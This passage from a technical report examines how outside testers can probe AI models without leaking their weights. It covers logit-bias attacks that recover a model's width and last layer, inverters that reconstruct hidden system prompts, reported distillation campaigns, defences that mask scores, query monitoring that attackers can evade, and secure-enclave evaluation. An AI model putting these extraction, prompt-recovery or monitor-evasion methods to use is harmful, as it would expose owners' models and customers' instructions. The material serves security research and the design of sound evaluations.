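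Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. Each of the first 2,048 lists added another substantial singular value, and further lists added none, so slightly more than 2,048 lists were enough to show the width. For five of the six open models tested, the estimate was exact or off by one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the attack gave 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

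The same calculation also recovers $W$, but in an altered form. Suppose the owner doubled every weight in the first column of $W$ and the model halved the first hidden number. All the logits would stay the same, so the tester could not tell the two versions apart. More generally, for any invertible $h \times h$ matrix $G$,

$$W g = (W G)(G^{-1} g)$$

and the tester recovers $WG$ without knowing $G$. Carlini and colleagues prove that the exact $W$ cannot be recovered from the logits of a standard transformer, the design behind most language models.

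In the LLaMA model above, $W$ has about 131 million entries, roughly 2% of all the weights, and $G$ leaves about 17 million numbers undetermined. Learning the width is probably more useful than learning $W$, because width tends to rise with the model's total size. In a simple transformer, the number of weights is roughly 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width, so a competitor who can guess the number of layers can estimate the size. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequence of learning the last layer, and no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers.

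### Getting all the scores from a limited interface

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial interface that returned every logit. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and its logit bias setting let users add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Developers use this setting to steer a model's output, but an attacker can also use it to push an unlikely token into the top five, which reveals its log-probability.

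Let $R$ be the token that was already most likely, and let $B$ be the bias added to token $i$. The interface returns log-probabilities $y_i$ and $y_R$. Each is a logit minus the same softmax term, which cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other:

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Suppose the tester adds 20 to a token's logit and reads log-probabilities of −0.01 for that token and −5.01 for $R$. The token's original logit relative to $R$ was −0.01 + 5.01 − 20 = −15. Without the bias, the token would be about three million times less likely than $R$, so ordinary sampling would almost never produce it.

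One query can measure four tokens this way, with the fifth place reserved for $R$. Measuring a full vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 queries for a single prompt. Finding the width takes fewer queries per prompt, because the tester can measure a subset of tokens slightly larger than the width. For a width of 2,048, the tester needs a little over 500 queries for each of a little over 2,000 prompts, or about a million in all.

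The attack still works if the interface hides the log-probabilities and returns only the chosen token, but it takes more queries. The tester can search for the smallest bias that makes token $i$ the top choice. For the token in the example, biases of 50 and 25 are enough but 12.5 is not, so the smallest sufficient bias lies between 12.5 and 25. Each further query halves the interval, as in the boundary search on classifiers. Carlini and colleagues reduced the search to 3.7 queries per token by handling several tokens at once, compared with 0.25 when the interface showed five log-probabilities.

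They ran the main attack on OpenAI models with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed the widths they found.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | \$1 | \$4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | \$2 | \$12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | \$2 | \$12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | unpublished | \$200 | \$2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | unpublished | \$800 | \$8,000 (estimate) |

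The last three figures for the full layer are estimates because the team chose not to extract those weights. The paper's headline figure of under \$2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo applies to the cheaper of the two versions. OpenAI asked the team not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models, which suggests that it considered even a model's width worth protecting.

### What interfaces return now

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. OpenAI had already removed a way to get log-probabilities for the tokens of a prompt. That feature would have made the attack cheaper, but it also gave honest testers a convenient way to score a rare answer.

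The changes do not seem to have closed the route completely. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's interface as offering logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token. With these, a tester can use bisection to find the smallest bias that makes any chosen token the top choice. Subtracting that bias from the log-probability of the usual top token gives the chosen token's log-probability.

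A private test can also give the tester outputs that the public interface no longer provides, since AL2 access includes log-probabilities and AL3 includes all logits. A tester with all the logits doesn't need the bias trick or a million queries. The model produces a list of logits for every token it writes, so if the texts are varied, three answers of 1,000 tokens each would contain enough lists to find a width of 2,048 and to recover the last layer up to the unknown $G$.

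### Recovering a hidden prompt

Owners and their customers often put hidden instructions before the user's text. These may describe how the assistant should behave, what it must refuse or which tools it can use. The instructions influence the hidden vector at every step, so they influence the probabilities even of tokens that the model never writes. For example, if a hidden instruction is to answer in French, French words may become more likely even when the model replies in English.

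Nazir and colleagues trained a second model, the inverter, to reconstruct the prompt from these probabilities. They first had to reduce the data, since a full list of log-probabilities can have 100,000 entries for every token of the answer. In the five-token model, the logit of C minus that of B is always the first hidden number, and C minus A is always the second, so three log-probabilities contain everything that all five do. An attacker who doesn't know $W$ gets the hidden vector only up to a fixed transformation, but the inverter can learn to use it in that form.

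For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this reduces the number of log-probabilities needed per token from 100,277 to about 4,600, based on an outside estimate of the model's width. Needing fewer per token lets the inverter use many tokens of an answer, whereas the earlier log-probability method used only the first. Some parts of a prompt affect only later tokens of the answer. When Nazir and colleagues gave the same inverter 32 tokens instead of 16, the share of coding prompts it recovered word for word rose from 23.4% to 56.7%.

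The table shows exact recovery from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model, with the best settings they tried.

| Hidden prompts | Best earlier method | Nazir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions like those used in training | 23.4% | 51.1% |
| Coding requests | 16.9% | 60.5% |
| Requests from a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset | 6.6% | 13.0% |

Asking the model to reveal its prompt recovered none of these prompts exactly. Asking worked much better on the base version of Llama 2, which has had no chat training, and beat the inverter on two of the three sets. The inverter recovered fewer prompts from the newer Llama 3 Instruct than from Llama 2 Chat, with exact recovery of 32.6%, 21.6% and 5.1% on the three sets when it was given 32 tokens. Hidden system instructions were harder to recover than ordinary prompts, though Nazir and colleagues report strong results on those too.

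The inverter was trained on 2 million prompts. Doing this with a closed model would mean collecting about 147 billion log-probabilities, 4,600 for each of 16 tokens per prompt. Nazir and colleagues therefore propose a way to train the inverter on one model and use it on another. Even then, reading 32 tokens of one answer takes about 147,000 log-probabilities. At 3.7 queries each, that is more than half a million queries, unless the interface returns full log-probabilities, in which case a single answer is enough.

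This leak is unimportant in many tests because the owner has already given the tester the system prompt, as even AL1 requires. It matters more when a tester works on a customer's product and the model's owner has no right to reveal the customer's instructions.

### Copying behaviour by training on answers

Distillation trains one model, often a smaller one, on the outputs of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation is closely related to training a surrogate for an attack, but the distilled model has to be good at the task, not just share the original's weaknesses.

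The copier sends prompts, saves the answers and trains the new model to make each saved answer more likely, by minimising the negative log-probability that the copy gives to the whole answer. If the copy gives the original's next token a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.6 to the total, but only 0.1 if training raises the probability to 0.9. This method needs only the text of the answers. If log-probabilities are also available, the copier can train on the probabilities the original gave to other tokens, so the copy learns more from each query.

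In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying its Claude models at scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The campaigns concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

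Some of the requests resembled ordinary test work. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, and Anthropic says the grades supplied the reward for training another model. DeepSeek also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This lets a copier collect reasoning to train on even if the interface hides the original trace.

Other companies and governments have made similar claims. Google reported a case involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. OpenAI told a US House committee that Chinese firms had gone from collecting reasoning to running pipelines that also clean data and train on preferences, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting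 Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six firms that the agencies say took billions of tokens through millions of requests. One of them, Z.AI, used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

These accounts come from the companies that lost the data and from their government, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for chip export controls it already supported. Anthropic's totals count exchanges and don't show how much of the finished models' ability came from them. The practice isn't confined to China. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Still, the reports are good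 evidence that companies consider answers worth taking in bulk, whereas nobody has reported a comparable effort to recover a model's last layer.

A model's reasoning appears to be the most useful part of its answers to someone trying to copy it. Anthropic called transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most useful data for a copier in an October post quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, and had by then restricted access to this reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that its new methods cut the data copiers collected by around 90 to 99%. This is the company's own estimate, and copiers may adapt.

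### How many queries testing and extraction need

The table compares the tests described earlier with the attacks in this section. The figures are only roughly comparable, because a query may be one short prompt or a long exchange.

| Purpose | What the interface returns | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a jailbreak attempt succeeds no more than 1% of the time | Text | 300 |
| Attack 1,000 images with up to 5,000 queries each | Labels | Up to 5 million |
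| Train a surrogate of a digit classifier | Labels | 6,400 |
| Find a language model's width of 2,048 | All logits | A few answers |
| Find the same width | Five log-probabilities, with logit bias | Under 4 million |
| Recover the last layer of that model | Five log-probabilities, with logit bias | Under 40 million |
| Copy abilities, in the campaigns reported in 2026 | Text | 100,000 to over 13 million |

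For classifiers, a robustness test can easily take more queries than extraction. A label-only attack on 1,000 images may produce millions of labels, many of them near the decision boundary, where they are most informative about the model. A log of these queries and labels isn't ideal for training a copy, since most of the images are slight variations on the 1,000 originals. But the digit classifier's attackers started from only 100 drawings, so an owner should assume that a log of this size can produce at least a useful surrogate.

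A jailbreak test on a language model is usually small. Three hundred attempts, or even 3,000, are far fewer than the exchanges in any of the reported copying campaigns, and many of the answers will be refusals. If the interface returns only text, fear of distillation is therefore probably the wrong reason for an owner to refuse outside jailbreak testing.

Capability tests come closer to the query volumes used for copying. A tester who samples 100 answers to each of 1,000 tasks collects 100,000 answers, as many as the queries in Google's case. Over 20 business days, that is 5,000 answers a day, which a modest automated set-up could handle. Matching MiniMax's 13 million in the same time would take 650,000 a day, or more than seven a second around the clock. A query budget can therefore prevent copying on MiniMax's scale without affecting most tests, but a limit low enough to prevent DeepSeek's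 150,000 exchanges could also stop a thorough capability test.

### When an honest test log is enough

How much a tester can learn about the model depends more on what the log records with each answer than on the number of answers. A tester who asks for all the logits to measure rare failures can also compute the model's width from a few long answers. None of the queries would look suspicious, because the calculation works with ordinary prompts. If the log contained only text, the same tester would learn almost nothing about the width.

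Raw reasoning, which testers receive even at AL1, makes the log more useful to someone trying to copy the model. A capability test that records it produces the material that Anthropic says copiers want most. The tester also scores the answers, so a copier with the log can pick out the successful attempts without having to score them. A log of a few thousand solved problems is probably too small to reproduce a model's general ability, but it might be enough to improve another model at one kind of task.

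Tests of dangerous abilities are the most sensitive case. The Tribune reports that Anthropic says Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, extracted cyber abilities from leading American models to develop its GLM-5.3. Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. A cyber evaluation of a helpful-only model would record complete, successful attacks that the public version refuses to describe. Even far fewer than millions of these records would be valuable to a criminal or to someone copying the model.

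Safeguard tests can leak the filter in a similar way. If the owner returns the classifier's score for every prompt, someone could use the log of prompts and scores to train a copy of the classifier. They could then search for prompts that fool the copy, with no query limit or risk of a ban, and try only the best ones on the real product. The surrogate attacks on image classifiers suggest that even a mediocre copy could help, though text filters are harder to imitate than a digit classifier.

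All of these uses are possible after the test ends. Anyone who obtains the log can compute the singular values or train on the transcripts without querying the model again, so an owner who monitors only the interface would not notice.

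## Can the interface hide the model without spoiling the test?

Changing the interface is often the easiest way for an owner to protect a model during a test. The owner can return fewer signals, alter the answers slightly, restrict the queries, or run the tester's experiments on its own servers and send back only the results. Most of these measures also limit what an honest tester can learn, because testers and thieves learn from the same answers.

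### Returning fewer signals

Some kinds of extraction take many more queries when the interface hides scores. Without log-probabilities, Carlini and colleagues' attack on the last layer takes about 15 times as many, and removing the logit bias setting as well would block the attack in the form they describe.

Labels alone still reveal a lot, though. A linear classifier adds up weighted inputs and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) prove in *Model Privacy* that the error of the best copy of such a classifier shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of labels the attacker has collected. With ten times as many labels, the copy disagrees with the original about a tenth as often. To copy a language model's behaviour, an attacker needs only the text it produces.

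Without scores, the tester needs far more queries for an attack and finds rare answers much harder to detect, so the model looks stronger than it is under a fixed query budget. But the tester at least knows that the scores are missing and can choose an attack that uses only labels. Altered scores can do more harm because they look usable, and the tester may rely on them.

### Weighing protection against damage

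Wang, Yang and Ding also provide a way to compare defences that alter the answers. In their framework, the model's true answer to query $X_i$ is $f^*(X_i)$, and the owner returns $\tilde Y_i = f^*(X_i) + e_i$, where $e_i$ is a perturbation. After $n$ answers, the attacker builds a copy, $\hat f_n$. The privacy level of a defence $M$ is

$$\text{PL}_n(M) = \inf_{Q,\,T}\ \sup_{f^*}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f^*, \hat f_n)\big]$$

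where $Q$ is the attacker's way of choosing queries, $T$ is the attacker's learning algorithm, and $\ell$ measures how far the copy is from the original, for example by the average squared error. For each attack, the supremum picks the model on which that attack does worst, from a family of possible models. The infimum then picks the attack with the smallest worst-case error. The privacy level is therefore the error left to the best attacker in the worst case. This is the worst case for the attacker, so an owner whose model is easier to copy than others in the family may have less protection than the number suggests.

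The utility loss is the average damage to honest users' answers:

$$u_n(M) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f^*(X_i), \tilde Y_i\big)\Big]$$

A model owner could get excellent privacy by returning pure noise, but the output would be useless to everyone. Wang and colleagues therefore compare defences only at the same utility loss.

Suppose a model multiplies ten inputs by ten secret weights and adds up the results. Each exact answer gives the attacker one equation with ten unknowns, so ten well-chosen queries reveal all the weights. The easiest way is to set each input to 1 in turn and the others to 0, which makes each answer equal to that input's weight.

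Now suppose the owner adds independent noise with a variance of 1 to every answer. If the attacker's inputs are also independent with a variance of 1, the best-fitting copy has an expected squared error of about $10/n$ after $n$ queries. Reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 1,000 queries, and reaching 0.001 takes about 10,000. In general, the number of queries needed for a squared error of $\varepsilon$ is of order $1/\varepsilon$.

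With the noise, the attacker needs 1,000 or more queries instead of ten, but honest users get much less accurate answers. Each answer they receive has an expected squared error of 1, while the attacker's copy has an error of 0.01 after 1,000 queries, so the copy is much more accurate than the service. Some of the noisy answers are too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancel when the attacker fits one model to all of them. A user with a single question has only one answer, so they can't average out its error.

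Adding independent noise to labels protects the model even less. If the owner randomly flips a fixed share of a linear classifier's labels, below half, the copy's error still falls in proportion to $1/n$, as it would without a defence.

### Perturbations that depend on the queries

To leave the attacker with a lasting error, the owner needs perturbations that don't cancel out. The simplest option is to add the same constant to every answer. The attacker then learns the model plus the constant, and more queries don't help. But an attacker who knows even one true answer could work out the constant and subtract it.

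Wang and colleagues' Order Disguise uses a less obvious pattern. It assumes that the secret model is a polynomial, such as a quadratic, and that the attacker doesn't know its degree. The attacker fits polynomials of several degrees and chooses between them with a standard criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra terms. The owner waits for the whole batch of queries, picks a degree $k$ higher than the true one, and adds two perturbations:

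- a pattern of degree $k$ that no lower-degree polynomial can reproduce, which makes the criterion favour degree $k$;
- a multiple of each query's $k$-th power, which makes the resulting copy inaccurate.

The owner then scales the total to the utility loss it will accept. The attacker mistakes the perturbation for part of the model and fits it too. Under the proof's conditions, the attacker's error can grow without limit relative to the damage to honest users as the number of queries rises. With independent noise, the attacker's error is only about the utility loss divided by $n$.

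In a simulation, an attacker recovered the model $(2x-1)^2$ from 20 queries when there was no defence. Of the five options tested, including no defence, only Order Disguise left the attacker with a larger error than honest users. But its utility loss in the main comparison was 0.25, which few customers would accept because it corresponds to a typical error of 0.5 on answers between 0 and 1.

The proof also relies on assumptions that do not hold in adversarial testing. It requires that the owner know how the attacker learns and see every query before answering any, and that the attacker draw queries at random from the same distribution as honest users. A tester running HopSkipJump instead chooses each group of queries after seeing the previous answers, and concentrates them near the decision boundary. Wang and colleagues leave defences against such sequential queries as an open problem. Their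 proof for Order Disguise covers only models with a single numerical input.

A more realistic experiment used a hate-speech detector trained on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments. Without a defence, 1,000 queries were enough to build a copy with 85% accuracy. At an assumed price of one cent per query, the copy would cost \$10, compared with over \$1,000 to label the original training data. Randomly shuffling the probabilities in some answers barely hindered the attacker.

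Another of their defences, Misleading Shift, moves every answer towards whichever class is most common among the queries. The copy then labelled almost everything as one class. Its F1 score, which combines the share of toxic comments it flagged with the share of flagged comments that were toxic, fell almost to zero.

The same shift could ruin a test of the detector. Suppose the detector gives a comment a 60% chance of being toxic and a 40% chance of being normal. If most of the queries are normal, the owner might add 1 to the logarithm of the normal class's probability. After rescaling, that class has a probability of about 64%, so the interface labels the comment normal. The tester records a failure that the underlying model doesn't have. If most of the queries are toxic, the shift favors the toxic class and can hide real failures.

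### False security from altered scores

A defence can also mislead a tester while leaving every label unchanged. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.973, and a small change to the image lowers it to 0.971. If the interface rounds to two decimal places, it returns 0.97 both times. The tester then estimates a slope of zero and can't tell which way to change the image.

Noise causes a similar problem. If the owner adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each score, the difference between two scores has a typical error of 0.014, seven times the change the tester is trying to measure. The tester would have to repeat each query about 50 times to make the error as small as the change. The noise affects only the search, so the model is no harder to fool than before.

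Researchers first studied this problem in white-box attacks, under the names "gradient masking" and "obfuscated gradients". *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) cites a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner for attacks that broke many defences relying on gradient masking. Masking can also happen by accident. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), classifiers trained on voting data were often so confident that limited numerical precision turned their gradients into zeros. The models looked robust until the researchers changed the attack's loss function. In *Keep It Real* (2025), one compression-based defence did well against attacks that used its own gradients but failed against black-box attacks and attacks that used substitute gradients.

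Fu and colleagues found the same false robustness in AAA-linear, a 2022 defence for black-box interfaces. It changes the reported margin, the gap between the top score and the runner-up. An attacker normally keeps a change to the image if the margin falls. AAA-linear divides the possible margins into intervals and reverses the direction of change within each one. With intervals of length 6, it reports a true margin of 5 as 1 and a true margin of 4 as 2. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 therefore sees the reported margin rise and discards the change.

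An attacker who suspects this can switch direction after a run of failures and keep changes that raise the reported margin. Fu and colleagues tested this strategy on 1,000 ImageNet images the model had classified correctly, with 2,500 queries per image and ε = 0.05. They also tested their own Dashed Line Defense, which breaks the reported margin into many short pieces, some rising and some falling, so neither direction is reliable. The table shows the share of images the model still classified correctly. In the annealing attack, the attacker sometimes accepts an apparently worse image to escape a dead end.

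| Attack | No defence | AAA-linear | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Switching direction | 5.9% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
| Annealing | 58.1% | 61.9% | 60.9% |

Neither defence changes any labels, so every adversarial example that fools the undefended model also fools the defended one. The standard attack on the undefended model found such examples for 98.4% of the images. A tester who saw only the scores from Dashed Line Defense could report 72% robustness for a model that has almost none.

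Fu and colleagues treat the 60.9% under annealing as the worst case for their defence. But the same attack left the undefended model with 58.1%, so the attack seems weak with or without a defence. A label-only attack would avoid the problem, because these defences don't affect it.

Other defences randomise the scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the logits by a new random number, $m$, for each query. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0, the top probability is about 0.51 when $m$ is 0.5 and over 0.9999 when $m$ is 10, but the label stays the same. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, this cut the success rate of a leading score-based attack from 100% to 43%.

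A tester can repeat each query and average the scores. Against a simpler defence that adds noise to the image, averaging ten answers raised the attack's success rate from 57% to 83%. Against random scaling, the rate rose only from 36% to 43%. But there may be a better way to attack random scaling than averaging. If the interface returns the scaled logits, the tester can divide one gap between logits by another:

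$$\frac{m z_1 - m z_2}{m z_1 - m z_3} = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{z_1 - z_3}$$

The random number $m$ cancels in the ratio, which is 0.5 for any $m$ in the example above. The ratio falls to zero as the second class's score approaches the first's, which gives an attacker the signal they need. The scaling also does little to hide a model's width, because multiplying a list of logits by a number doesn't add a new direction. An owner could therefore spoil the robustness test without stopping that kind of extraction.

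In October, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) introduced another defence that changes what attackers can learn about the gradient from the scores. The defence lowered the success rates of the attacks tested, including adaptive ones, without reducing ordinary accuracy, but increased response time by about 15%. Such defences may be worthwhile on a public interface because they make attacks that rely on scores harder. But a lower success rate doesn't show that the model has fewer adversarial examples. For an outside test, the owner should also provide the original scores so that the tester can measure the model and the defended product separately.

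Testers who can't get the original scores can still look for warning signs. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) checks that attacks succeed more often with more steps and with larger permitted changes. White-box attacks should normally beat black-box ones. If a label-only attack beats a score-based attack on the same budget, the scores may be misleading, or the score-based attack may be inefficient.

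### Limiting and monitoring queries

A query limit can prevent copying that needs millions of answers, but it does little to protect a small model or one whose interface reveals a lot with each answer. A limit low enough to stop someone copying the ten-weight model or the hate-speech detector would also prevent most adversarial tests. Even a moderate limit ends searches early, so the tester should report the success rate at several query budgets to show whether the rate was still rising when the queries ran out.

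Monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across queries, typically by storing past queries and flagging new ones that closely resemble them, such as the many near-identical images used to estimate a gradient. *Robustness of Multi-Component Machine Learning Systems* (Hooda, 2025) shows that monitoring alone can't secure a model because attackers can adapt their queries to avoid detection.

An honest tester will also trigger the monitor, because the job requires sending such queries. If the monitor blocks those queries, the test measures the monitor and the model together. The owner can exempt the tester's account from blocking, as OpenAI did when it exempted UK AISI from its bans, and still keep a log. But a full log reveals the tester's questions to the owner, so for capability tests the owner may do better to record only the number of queries and the type and amount of data returned.

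### Running the test on the owner's servers

With structured access, the tester sends an experiment to the model instead of receiving the signals needed to run the experiment elsewhere. In the most flexible version, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, the tester can run any white-box method through the interface but can't copy the weights.

Suppose a tester wants to find a jailbreak with GCG. The tester submits the forbidden request and the attack program. The owner's server runs the whole search and returns only the final prompt and the model's answer. The attack uses exact gradients, but the tester never sees them.

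The tester can study activations in a similar way. To check whether the model tracks a user's politics, the tester submits 1,000 labelled conversations and the code for a probe. The server records the activations, trains the probe and returns its accuracy on held-out conversations. This seems better than adding noise to every score, because the server can apply any rounding or noise after the search or training has finished.

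Working versions of this already exist for open-weight models. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a programming tool, NNsight, and a remote service, NDIF, that lets researchers experiment on models too large for their own machines. The researcher writes ordinary code to read or change values inside the network, and NNsight converts it into an "intervention graph", a list of operations and their dependencies. NDIF runs the graph on its servers and stores the results for the researcher to collect. It can handle models such as Llama 3.1 405B by splitting their weights across many processors.

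This shows that remote experiments on a very large model are practical, but not that they can keep a model secret, since anyone can download Llama's weights. For closed models, Casper and colleagues point to OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5, which let customers change the model without giving them its weights. Fine-tuning is only one operation, and they consider designing a flexible, thorough and secure interface an open research problem.

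The results can still leak the weights. Casper and colleagues warn that a tester who sees the products of weights and activations may be able to reconstruct parameters. Many layers in a language model multiply a list of input activations $a$ by a table of weights $W$ to produce $y = Wa$. If the interface returns both $a$ and $y$, each token gives the tester a new set of equations for $W$, as each exact answer did for the ten-weight model. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 tokens with independent activations, about the length of a long article, would be enough to recover the whole table, apart from rounding errors. An owner who returns all the raw activations, as AL3 allows, may therefore give away much of the model.

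Raw gradients can reveal just as much. For the two-input model $3x_1 - x_2$, the gradient is (3, −1), which gives all of the model's coefficients. A large network's gradient is much harder to decode because it mixes the effects of many layers, but the owner should still return an attack's result instead of the gradients where possible.

Returning only averages doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose a neuron's average activation is 0.52 over 100 prompts and 0.50 over the first 99. Its activation on the last prompt must be $100 \times 0.52 - 99 \times 0.50 = 2.5$. A tester could repeat this for other neurons and prompts to recover all the raw data. Tlaie and Farrell recommend restricting the types of query and adding noise to results. Noise in a final average probably does less damage to a test than noise in every step of an attack. But the owner has to limit repeated requests, because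 a tester could average the answers to remove the noise.

A tester's program could also hide information in its results. For example, it could report a success rate of 41.7362%, with the last few digits encoding part of a weight. The owner could round the result to 42%, allow only approved operations, or inspect the code before running it. Inspection would reveal the tester's methods to the owner, and a strict list of operations might prevent the tester from trying a new attack. Casper and colleagues suggest a process in which the owner can object to a request and someone else settles the dispute.

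One proposal is to give testers full access to a mock model, so that they can develop and debug their code before submitting it to run on the real one. This would reduce exploratory requests and failed runs on the owner's servers. However, the mock model needs a structure similar to the real model's, which may reveal part of the architecture. The tester must also trust the owner to run the submitted code on the right model and return the real results, unless secure hardware or a cryptographic proof can confirm that the owner did so.

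## How can a model be tested on hardware that neither side can read?

Running a tester's experiments on the owner's servers keeps the weights secret but exposes the test prompts to the owner. Sending the weights to the tester would protect the prompts instead, but owners almost never agree to it. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights in readable form just to keep a benchmark secret.

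Prompts the owner has seen can end up in training data and inflate a later model's score, and this may happen often. Trask and colleagues cite one study that found signs of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models, and another in which leaks raised larger models' scores more. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the first study's abstract gives no such fraction, so "half" is Trask and colleagues' own reading. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that outside evaluations protected the evaluators' secrets less well than the owners'.

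In a double-blind evaluation, the model processes the prompts on a machine that neither side can read. This requires a secure enclave, a part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that the machine's operator can't read it.

### Encrypting the memory

Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and messages on a network. But a processor has to decrypt data to compute with it, and whoever runs an ordinary server can then read the data from memory. An enclave prevents this by encrypting data whenever it leaves the processor for memory. The chip creates a temporary key when the enclave starts, keeps it hidden from all software, and destroys it when the enclave stops.

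On large servers, the enclave is usually a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that may share its hardware with others. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA offers similar protection on its GPUs, the processors that do most of a language model's arithmetic. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that the purpose is to separate roles, so that a cloud company runs the chip, the manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the manufacturer would have to collude to read the data.

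### Checking the software before sending a secret

Encrypted memory doesn't protect the data if the program inside the enclave sends it out. An administrator might also log in remotely and change the program after the tester has approved it. Both sides therefore need to know exactly which software the enclave is running, and that software has to lack features such as remote login.

They identify the software by its hash, a short number computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same one. As the machine starts up, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware to the operating system to the application. This is called measurement. A common way to combine the layers is

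$$m_i = H\big(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(L_i)\big)$$

where $L_i$ is the $i$-th layer, $H$ is the hash function, and $\|$ means joining two numbers end to end. Each value depends on the one before it, so a change to the operating system alters the final value even if the application is the same.

The chip then signs the measurements to produce an attestation report. The signing key comes from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the certificate to confirm that a genuine chip signed the report. If the secret numbers leak, this check no longer proves that the report came from a genuine chip.

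A hash shows that a file is the expected one, but not what the file does. If the software has public source code and a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the code gets an identical file, the tester can find out. The tester, or someone the tester trusts, compiles the code, hashes the result and compares it with the report. A single honest person who finds a mismatch can expose a substitution. The chip's firmware is an exception, because its source is closed and everyone has to trust the manufacturer. Trask and colleagues point out that every customer gets the same firmware, so a cloud company can't prepare a special version for one victim.

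Before sending any prompts, the tester makes four checks:

1. The signature on the report leads back to the manufacturer's certificate.
2. The report contains a random number that the tester has just chosen, so it can't be an old report sent again.
3. Every measurement matches the software that the tester has agreed to.
4. The report includes a public key that the enclave created when it started. The tester uses this key to set up an encrypted connection that only this enclave can read.

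The owner makes the same checks before sending the weights, so neither side has to rely on the other's results. A GPU has its own signing key and produces its own report. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a service that checks the GPU's report together with the processor's, after which the owner can release the model's decryption key.

### Letting each side hide its code

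These checks protect one customer from a cloud company, but a double-blind test has to protect two customers from each other. Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The millionaires could agree on a short public program that takes both figures, outputs the name of the richer person and deletes everything. After checking that an enclave is running that program, each sends in their figure.

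The puzzle works because both millionaires can read the whole program. In a model test, the code that runs the model may reveal its architecture, and the code that scores the answers may reveal the tester's methods. Each side wants to keep its own code private, but neither should approve code it can't read.

The proposed solution relies on secret code being made of ordinary parts. A language model multiplies tables of numbers, adds lists and applies functions such as softmax, and public libraries such as PyTorch contain all these operations. The secret is in their order and sizes. The owner can therefore black out sections of the code, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that each hidden section calls only operations on an approved list. The list can include addition, which can't open a network connection, but not a function that starts a web server. The tester can then approve the code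 without reading the hidden sections, knowing that they can't send the prompts out.

The list limits where the data can go, but the tester still can't see what the hidden code computes. Using only multiplication and addition, the code could run a smaller or more cautious model than the one on sale and still pass every check. Attestation has a similar gap because it identifies the software but not the weights, which are loaded later as data. To show that the result applies to the public product, the two sides would also need a fingerprint of the weights and a way to confirm that the product uses the same ones.

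Hidden scoring code is harder to approve. The tester receives its output, so the owner must ensure that the output doesn't contain the weights. Trask and colleagues want the approved operations to be limited to those that don't leak intellectual property, but this rule is much harder to define than a ban on network access. Even an ordinary operation like copying a number could put the weights in the output if the code can read them. The simplest protection is to give the scoring code only the model's answers, but this rules out tests that need activations or gradients.

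### The Gemini test, from launch to shutdown

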